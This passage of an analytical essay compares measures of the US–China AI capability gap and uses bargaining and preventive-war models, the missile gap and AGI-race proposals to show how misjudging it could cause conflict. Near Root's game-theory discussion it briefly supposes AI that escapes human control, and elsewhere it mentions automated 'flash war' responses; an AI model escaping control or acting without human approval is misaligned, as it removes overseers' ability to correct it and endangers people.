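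By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. At that point, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and the best Chinese models, both from Alibaba, scored 145.3. A single model's score is often uncertain by several points either way.

METR, an American research organisation, measures the length of the tasks a model can do, judged by how long they take skilled people. Its researchers time people on software tasks that take from seconds to many hours, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate, though the model itself may finish a five-hour task in minutes. By METR's figures from January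 2026, the horizon was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR has also tested some Chinese models, and found DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 about as capable as the best American ones from late 2024, which agrees fairly well with the ECI.

Most people can understand an hour of skilled work more easily than a point on an index. But METR's tasks are mostly programming problems with clear right answers, and a 50 percent success rate is too low for many military or commercial jobs.

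### What a lead of ten points is worth

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". The same lead can matter a lot for one task and very little for another. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult but have different slopes. An ECI increase from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25 to 72 percent on the steeper one, a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on the other.

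Breaking into a rival's electricity grid also has a difficulty and a slope, but nobody has measured them, so it is unclear whether the slope is so steep that a small lead could decide the outcome or so shallow that a large lead might barely help.

The same problem is easier to see on CAISI's scale. CAISI (2026) scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested by then, at 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)).

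| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

The 460-point gap makes almost no difference on routine office work, which both models nearly always get right, but an enormous difference on tasks of moderate difficulty. A government would have to know which tasks will matter in a dispute before it could say how much of an advantage the gap gives.

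Equal gaps in ECI points also can't be treated as equal gaps in capability. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

Percentages are worse, because they depend on the numbers chosen to set the scale. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". On the ECI in May 2026, the best American model led China's Kimi K2.6 by 159.4 to 151.6, or 5 percent. If Epoch AI had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the scores would be 59.4 and 51.6, and the lead would be 15 percent. The Next Web also compares its 2.7 percent with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points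 in 2023, but the figures may be on different scales.

### Why months don't solve the problem

Measuring a lag in months avoids the arbitrary units, but the gap in ability it represents depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. A rival six months behind is therefore 7 points behind at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. If progress sped up again, the gap between the two countries' models could double while the lag stayed at six months.

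The number of months also depends on how analysts count. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models appear at intervals and rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to match a trailing model with the leading model that scores just above or just below it, or compare smoothed trends.

Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored slightly less, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored slightly more. Kimi K2.6 was therefore roughly five to eight months behind the American models, and linear interpolation between their scores puts the lag at about seven months.

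Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points in the first months of 2026. At a rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Epoch AI also likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Four months is a reasonable estimate under one way of counting, but a government shouldn't plan as if it knew the lag to the month.

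### When a test becomes too easy

A test can no longer separate models that get nearly everything right. On the steeper of Epoch AI's two example benchmarks, a model with 160 points would score about 96 percent and one with 170 points about 99 percent, so a ten-point lead would appear as a gap of only about three percentage points.

CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include tests at both stages:

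| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

An official who saw only the mathematics results would conclude that China had caught up. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on the tests CAISI chose.

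CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, so its figure deserves some suspicion too. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of the tests were not public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on their answers. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. CAISI's figure of eight months is probably closer to the truth than DeepSeek's figure of two.

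Tests in news reports can also be too easy to distinguish between models. *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), El Financiero's Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes an experiment in which seven American and Chinese models each built a website for a fictional coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test could not show which models were more capable. It did show a large difference in price, with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

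METR's measurements also have a ceiling. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, and in May 2026 it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose the leader's true horizon is 40 hours and its rival's is 10. The leader is four times ahead, but a test that stops at 16 hours would show a ratio of 1.6. As the rival improved, it would appear to catch up even if the leader was improving just as fast.

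When the top scores on a test are near the maximum, the test makes the gap look too narrow. Testers can correct this by adding harder tasks, as Epoch AI does.

### Estimates of China's lag

According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, and V4 Pro did worse.

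Measuring the lag in months also leaves out cost. UK AISI estimated that one long attack attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make 71 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra attempts help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

UK AISI warned that its finding didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Businessweek wrote that it had practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs Google's Chrome browser,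 Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Both accounts may be right, since Kimi K3 could be nearly level at ordinary programming and far behind at hacking.

The latest estimate is higher still. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

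| Estimate | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months (4 to 14) | Chinese models behind American ones, many kinds of task, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Open-weight models behind closed ones, many kinds of task, early 2026 |
| CAISI | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, April 2026 |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only |
| Ahmed | Up to 9 months | Chinese models, November 2026 |

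The second row doesn't measure China's lag, although people often use it that way. Most of the best open models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also sell closed models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

These estimates all put the United States ahead, by roughly four to nine months. They are much less useful for judging whether the gap is growing, because a government could cite UK AISI to say that it is shrinking or Ahmed to say that it is growing. Officials already argue from such figures. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

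### Country rankings

Some rankings are meant to score a country's overall position in AI. The best known is Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Its 2024 edition combined 42 indicators, including research papers, private investment, computing infrastructure and public opinion, and ranked the United States first, China second and Britain third. Users can change the weights, which is sensible because the order can depend on them.

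Suppose State A scores 90 for its models and 40 for how widely its firms use AI, while State B scores 60 and 80.

| Weight on models / on use | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | **75** | 66 |
| 50 / 50 | 65 | **70** |
| 30 / 70 | 55 | **74** |

The states swap places when the weight on models falls below 57 percent, even though neither state has changed. A state that led on both indicators would rank first whatever the weights, so a ranking is more trustworthy when the leader is ahead on nearly everything.

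The United States leads China on some measures in Stanford's 2026 AI Index and trails on others. The Next Web reports from the index that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, while China installed industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Caixin Global (2026), also citing the index, reports that the United States produced 50 leading models to China's 30, but that China had 41 percent of the most important papers.

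If we give the leader on each indicator 100 points and the other country its proportional share, the United States gets 100 for investment and 11 for robots, while China gets 4 for investment and 100 for robots. With equal weights, the United States leads 56 to 52. With 45 percent on investment and 55 percent on robots, China leads 57 to 51. No evidence could settle whether 50 or 45 percent is the right weight for investment.

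The choice of indicator also matters. Figures for private investment leave out the money that China's government puts into AI companies, and counts of industrial robots include machines that weld cars, which may have little to do with the best language models.

### What the tests miss

Nearly all of these figures describe models that companies have released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It suggests adding about two months to the American lead for this reason. Epoch AI's data list Google's AI co-mathematician, a research system announced in May 2026, as unreleased and give no score for it.

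Release dates could become a worse guide to the AI gap if American companies start holding models back for longer safety tests, as ChinaTalk thinks American regulation may require. Six extra months of testing would at first cut a seven-month lag in release dates to one month, though neither country's ability had changed. ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies to slow down later, because they learn from new American models and would have to wait six months longer for them.

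Companies also restrict what a released model will do. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were switched off, but the versions sold to the public have them on. A foreign agency that tests a public version will therefore find it less capable at hacking than the version available to the American government. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Since Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, other governments could examine it freely.

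This gives Washington a better view of the gap than Beijing has. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and give it any test, while Chinese testers have to reach Claude through resellers and proxies and see only what Anthropic lets customers see.

Military versions are harder for everyone to observe. Chan testified to a US House committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. An armed force could train a public model further on secret data and connect it to its own sensors, and no public benchmark would include the result. American forces already use Claude within Maven, their targeting system, but Claude's public test scores are a poor guide to how well the whole system works. A military system could be better than the public model, or a year out of date if the armed force is slow to install updates.

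Stolen models are the most extreme case. A state that stole the weights (the trained numbers) of the best American model would have no lag on any task it had enough chips for, while its companies' own models still tested seven months behind. It would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know.

Distillation is easier to detect because the copier has to query the original model, which leaves records with the company that runs it. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic disclosed about 16 million such exchanges by Chinese companies in February 2026 and a campaign of 151 million by Alibaba in September. These numbers measure how much Chinese companies tried to copy, but not how much their models improved.

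Unreleased American models would make the true gap wider than the tests suggest, and a stolen model would make it narrower. Each government also knows more about its own hidden systems than about its rival's.

### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 many people changed their minds about the gap within days. On 20 January DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the industry, released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, but one that anyone could download. R1 was very good at mathematics and programming. It scores 139 on the ECI, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137), released in September 2024, and o1 (143), released in full that December, so it was between one and four months behind.

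Its reported cost attracted even more attention. DeepSeek had said that it trained a model for less than $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. The figure was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and came from multiplying the chip time by an assumed rental price:

**2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million**

DeepSeek's technical report stated that the $6 million covered only the official training of V3 and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out the further training that turned V3 into R1, and the purchase of the roughly 2,000 chips, which would have cost several times as much as renting them for two months. The $6 million was therefore not comparable with an American company's whole budget.

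DeepSeek's efficiency was real, however. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a seventh as much computation to train as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a less capable model, though the figure for Claude is speculative.

On 27 January, after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, which 80,000 Hours calls the biggest one-day loss in US stock market history. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the fall across American technology stocks at $1 trillion. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 a Sputnik moment for AI, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and Sacks said there was evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

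Neither country's AI changed over that weekend. R1 had been public for a week, and the cost figure had been public for a month. Anyone who had thought China was years behind was right to revise that belief sharply, but concluding that China had caught up went too far.

Later evidence supports the smaller revision. Chinese models stayed behind throughout 2025, and CAISI put DeepSeek's next flagship about eight months behind in April 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, in contrast to Kimi K3 and other Chinese models of 2026. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that R1, which caused the panic, mattered less in practice than later Chinese models that caused much less alarm.

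Later events also went against investors' other inference, that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. American technology companies then spent more on data centres than before, and by July 2025 Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before R1's release.

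## How could misjudging the gap lead to conflict?

A mistaken index is dangerous mainly when a government uses it, or a belief with the same error, to decide what to demand from a rival, what to concede or whether to attack.

### Do governments use such measures?

Some governments calculate power indices. The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, did so in its forecast *Global Trends 2030* (2012). According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, the Council expected power in 2030 to depend on technology, health, education and governance as well as GDP, population and military spending.

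An older measure used only GDP, military spending, population and technology. HuffPost reports that this measure, devised by the Strategic Assessments Group in Washington, put the US share of world power at about 25 percent for most of the period after the Cold War. China's share rose from 7 percent to about 12 percent by 2012 and was projected to match the US share around 2030. But Quartz's *In a single chart, why the US will be #1* concluded from *Global Trends 2030* that the United States would probably still be far ahead then, once analysts counted every aspect of power.

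The prediction of a tie in 2030 also relied on assumptions about future growth. China had gained five points in about 21 years, or a quarter of a point a year. Closing a 13-point gap by 2030 would have required the two countries to converge three times as fast.

Chinese researchers, including some at the armed forces' Academy of Military Science, have calculated scores for "comprehensive national power" since the 1980s. Their formulas combine political, diplomatic, economic and military factors, and institutes have reached different rankings. In 2017 the economist Hu Angang of Tsinghua University claimed that China had overtaken the United States. The next year a group of Tsinghua graduates demanded his dismissal because they thought he had misled the government and the public.

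Officials also rely on spies, diplomats and their own impressions, which may not match the figures, and none of this shows that an index ever decided a policy. In *The Elusive Balance* (1993), the political scientist William Wohlforth traces how American and Soviet leaders judged each other's power during the Cold War. He found that their judgements changed much more suddenly than the countries' measured resources did. For example, Soviet prestige rose sharply after the launch of Sputnik in 1957, though the Soviet economy and army were much the same as the month before.

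In an earlier study, Wohlforth found a similar pattern before the First World War. Many European officials dismissed Russia as weak after Japan defeated it in 1905, but within a decade they feared how powerful it would become. A better index of AI power might therefore help less than its designers hope. A dramatic event, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1, can change officials' minds before anyone updates the data.

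### How disagreement about strength can prevent a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand on the division they expect war to produce.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, such as control of a shipping route. The leader in AI thinks it would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The leader expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it demands at least 0.7.

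The rival puts the leader's chance of winning at only 0.5. It expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so it will concede at most 0.6. The leader demands 0.7, so the two cannot agree on a deal.

If the rival also put the leader's chance at 0.8, it would expect only 0.1 from war and would concede up to 0.9. Both sides would then prefer any split that gave the leader between 0.7 and 0.9 to a war. In general, such a deal exists as long as

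**leader's estimate of its chance − rival's estimate of the leader's chance ≤ leader's cost + rival's cost**

In the first case, the two governments' estimates differ by 0.3, but their combined losses from war would be only 0.2. The risk of conflict comes from their disagreement, since two governments that make the same mistake can still reach a deal.

The leader and its rival could try to compare evidence until they agreed on the size of the gap, but Fearon argues that this often fails because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. A rival would say it could defend its networks against the leader's AI whether or not it could, so the leader learns little from the claim.

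Smaller disagreements can also lead to war if the leader doesn't know what its rival believes. Suppose the leader is sure that its chance is 0.8. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival agrees and a 40 percent chance that the rival puts the figure at 0.7. A demand for 0.8 is safe, because the rival would accept it in either case. A demand for 0.9 succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise leads to a war worth 0.7, so on average it yields

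**0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82**

A leader that cares only about the average will accept a 40 percent risk of war to gain an extra 0.02.

### Four ways to misjudge the gap

Either government can overrate or underrate the leader's advantage. In the next table, one government always judges the advantage correctly, the other is wrong by 0.3, and each side loses 0.1 from fighting a war.

| Error | Leader's true chance | Leader's belief | Rival's belief | What the leader could get in a deal |
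|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader overrates its advantage | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No deal possible |
| Rival underrates the leader's advantage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | No deal possible |
| Leader underrates its advantage | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Rival overrates the leader's advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The same deadlock results whether the leading country is overconfident or its rival is complacent. In either case, each government thinks the other is being unreasonable, and neither can tell from the other's behaviour which of them has misjudged the gap.

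The opposite errors make a deal easier to reach, but it may be a bad one for the side that errs. A leader that underrates itself might settle for 0.4 when it could have expected 0.7 from a war. A rival that overrates the leader might give up 0.9 when it had no reason to give up more than 0.6.

A rival that judged the leader by its CINC score or GDP would probably underrate an advantage in AI. The leader would know what its unreleased models could do, so the two sides' estimates could differ widely. A rival that counted chips might overrate the advantage if many of them were idle. The leader might overrate itself if its officials assumed that an army that finds targets faster is more likely to win.

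### Attacking before the gap widens

War can also break out when both governments agree about the balance of power but expect it to change, because a state that is about to become stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength. Robert Powell analysed this case in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose the rival has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today but expects only a 0.2 chance next year, after the leader has better AI. If war loses each side 0.1, fighting today is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the rival. Next year the leader will expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will leave the rival at most 0.3. The leader could promise the rival 0.4 permanently, but nothing would stop it from demanding more once it was stronger. The rival therefore does better to attack now, even though both sides know the war would waste 0.2.

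The leader might avoid this by conceding more in the meantime. If half of the stake's value comes before the balance changes, the leader can let the rival have half of that, and then 0.3 of the rest:

**0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4**

That is as good for the rival as fighting. But if the balance changes so fast that only 5 percent of the value comes before the change, the rival would end up with only 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.34, even if the leader gave it that entire 5 percent. Sudden changes in power are therefore much more dangerous than slow ones of the same size. Diffusion through an economy takes decades, which leaves plenty of time for compensation, but a much better hacking model might not leave enough.

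Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added uncertainty about what the growing state is doing. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), they point out that many changes in power come from decisions, such as building nuclear weapons. If a rival could see every such programme, its threat to attack would usually deter the state from starting one. Preventive war becomes possible when the rival sees only ambiguous signs, and it may then attack a state that has no programme. One of their cases is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States launched largely over chemical, biological and nuclear programmes that Iraq turned out not to have.

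AI projects are harder for outsiders to assess than an army massing on a border. Outsiders can see data centres but not what runs in them, so a government could overestimate both how far ahead its rival is now and how quickly the rival will pull ahead.

### The missile gap

During the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, the United States badly misjudged the Soviet Union's missile strength. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. Few Americans had expected the Soviet Union to be first. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years.

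The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. In November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months. He knew he had hardly any intercontinental missiles. He hoped to get concessions that only a stronger state could expect, but the Western powers didn't leave.

President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet territory showed no large missile force. But he couldn't publish the evidence without revealing the secret flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. American satellites then began to photograph far more of the Soviet Union, and by September 1961 the intelligence agencies estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States had more of these missiles, and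 many more bombers that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could reach the United States.

The United States was ahead but had underestimated its advantage. In the simple bargaining model, this error should have made peace easier, though perhaps on worse terms for the United States. The error did not cause a war, but it helped to justify a large expansion of the American missile force, which continued after officials knew the truth.

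Correcting the error was also dangerous. In September 1961, during another crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen studied whether the United States could destroy the small Soviet force in a surprise attack. Kennedy never ordered one. In October his administration announced that it knew how weak the Soviet Union was, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. A year later Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities. He was probably trying in part to close the real gap, though historians disagree about how much that mattered compared with protecting Cuba's government.

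The case therefore shows the danger of error, but it gives little reason to think that accuracy alone prevents conflict. From an accurate estimate, American officials learned that they could win more than they had thought, and Soviet officials learned that they could no longer pretend.

### What governments might believe about AGI

Most research on AI and war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, that governments' perceptions of AGI could matter as much as the technology. He drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd for RAND, an American research organisation.

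"Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems" lists a sudden "wonder weapon" as one problem, such as an AI so good at finding flaws in computer networks that its owner could disable an enemy's ability to strike back in cyberspace. Another is instability during the race to develop AI. A government that believes its rival is close to such a weapon may attack or build up its forces, even if the weapon would never have worked.

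*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything). The usual case for an American race assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. But a rival that believes the same things has a strong reason to stop the United States by force. This argument is persuasive against anyone who holds both beliefs, but less so against someone who wants to stay ahead in AI for modest commercial or military benefits.

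In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also see danger in expecting the first state to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI industry harder to disable and preparing to counter whatever an adversary builds. These measures would reduce both how much a rival could gain by attacking and how much the United States had to fear from coming second.

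Warning officials about AGI could therefore be risky. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) describes a dilemma for people who advise governments on AI. Persuading officials that AI will soon be extremely powerful may make a preventive attack more likely, but saying nothing will leave them unprepared. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits when governments take powerful AI seriously. The dilemma is real despite this interest, but officials who first learn about AGI from a crisis would probably make worse decisions than those who had thought about it beforehand.

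Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive attacks in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. Preventive attacks seemed more likely if a state already had AGI and wanted to keep its monopoly than if a state wanted to stop a rival from getting one. This suggests that the stronger side is a concern as well as the weaker one. A state with a monopoly would have a better idea of what it stood to lose and might expect its new weapons to keep its losses in an attack low. If it overrated those weapons, it could start a war it couldn't win quickly.

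Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a gloomier conclusion with game theory. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. These invented payoffs, with the American one first, have that structure:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
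| **United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, though both would have gotten 3 by cooperating. In Root's models, wonder weapons and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse, while shared dangers, such as AI that escapes human control, can make cooperation worthwhile.

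The dilemma disappears if the penalty for sabotage is large enough. If retaliation lowers a side's payoff by 2 whenever it sabotages, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. Root's game shows how a trap could work, but its payoffs are assumptions about how much a state would gain by sabotage, which governments might misjudge.

### Would faster progress bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps argues that a faster AI race could be safer, whereas most people who worry about such a race want to slow it down. Her argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody knows how capable a rival's systems are or how the rival intends to use them.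 The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to miscalculate, so getting through it quickly may reduce the danger.

Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would respond to a blockade or sanctions. If both sides used similar simulations, their expectations might converge, which in Fearon's model would narrow the disagreement that prevents a deal.

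Kreps's argument assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for example through published tests or the size of training runs. She acknowledges that a state that shows its systems may lose out to one that hides them. Without this openness, a faster race looks worse. Companies have less time to test and publish, outside estimates become outdated sooner, and a six-month lag means a wider gap in ability. The balance also changes more suddenly, which leaves less time to arrange the compensation that could avert a preventive attack. Her argument depends mostly on openness, which governments could have without speeding up.

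Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks speed is the main problem, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security, and the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. By contrast, the Cold War superpowers had years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about nuclear deterrence. Brundage fears that a government might feel compelled to strike first on incomplete information if it believed a rival could soon neutralise its nuclear weapons.

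He also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides respond to each other's moves faster than people can intervene. This could start even if neither government had misjudged the power gap. But a government that overrated its rival's AI might be more willing to let machines respond without human approval, because it would expect people to be too slow.

### Deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage

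In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using fear of an AI monopoly to keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through covert interference and cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing data centres. A state that expected this would not make the attempt.

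This resembles the case in which Debs and Monteiro expect threats to work, since a state has little reason to start a programme that it knows its rivals can see and stop. MAIM therefore depends on governments having a fairly accurate view of each other's AI. They would have to recognise a dangerous project before it was too late and agree roughly on what counted as dangerous.

Errors in detection could be common. Suppose that 10 of every 100 large AI projects are close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the others. They would correctly flag 8 projects and wrongly flag 9. If states attacked every flagged project, more than half of the attacks would hit projects that posed no threat. Halving the false alarm rate would still leave more than a third of the attacks on harmless projects.

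IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is more optimistic about detection. It argues that China has strong reasons to track American AI closely and skilled intelligence services to do so, and that the targets have weak security. But it also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If that scepticism is mistaken, China could see exactly what American companies were doing and still underrate it until very late.

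Sabotage might also fail, since destroying one data centre would do little lasting damage if the company kept copies of its model elsewhere and could rent other chips. And a state that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to leave its own projects open to attack. Karl Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that no state can make its AI industry both as secure as possible and as vulnerable as possible. A RAND newsletter article, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

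*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses attacks on a rival's AI as a possible last resort. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a country dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence. He describes four phases: two states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart because nobody may be able to observe when AGI arrives.

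That warning is in tension with some of the options in his report. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and that bombing would carry the greatest risk of escalation. A government that can't tell whether its rival is about to reach AGI won't know whether it still has time for other options. Stokes seems aware of this problem, as he recommends a better system for tracking chips and test results and an exercise to explore when and how the United States might intervene. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that he also wants Washington to work out what intelligence it would need to justify such measures.

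Planning of this kind can change a rival's beliefs. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in a Chinese state-run newspaper, called the idea indistinguishable from terrorism and stressed how close CNAS was to the US government. The editorial was partly propaganda, so it isn't a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders think. But a Chinese official might reasonably conclude that the United States was at least considering an attack, and respond by hiding or scattering data centres, which would make American estimates of the gap less accurate.

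### Does uncertainty make governments cautious?

A government that doesn't know how strong its rival is may prefer to wait. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on the risks of an AGI race, says that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage officials from taking large risks over a danger they can't judge.

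In the earlier example, doubt about the decline could lead the rival to wait. Suppose it thinks its chance of victory is equally likely to fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.5. The best deal it could hope for later would give it 0.3 if its chance fell and 0.6 if it didn't, an average of 0.45, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by attacking now. It would attack only if it thought the decline was more than two-thirds likely. A leader that drove a harder bargain would make attacking more tempting, but doubt would still give the rival a reason to wait.

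Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a similar argument in Kreps and colleagues' collection. They expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time, and a state with a temporary lead to be unsure how large it is or how long it will last. Neither condition gives a state much reason to take a dramatic gamble. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American progress, since it could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use.

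These are good reasons to think a deliberate attack is unlikely in any given year, but they are less reassuring about disputes already under way. In the model, governments fail to reach a deal because they disagree about the odds, not because they are unsure of them. Two governments that are both very unsure can easily make a deal if they both put the leader's chance of winning at 0.65, but two that are confident in different estimates can't. Precise-looking indices could make the disagreement worse if each government trusted the one that favoured it, as Americans and Chinese could have done with the competing forecasts for 2030.

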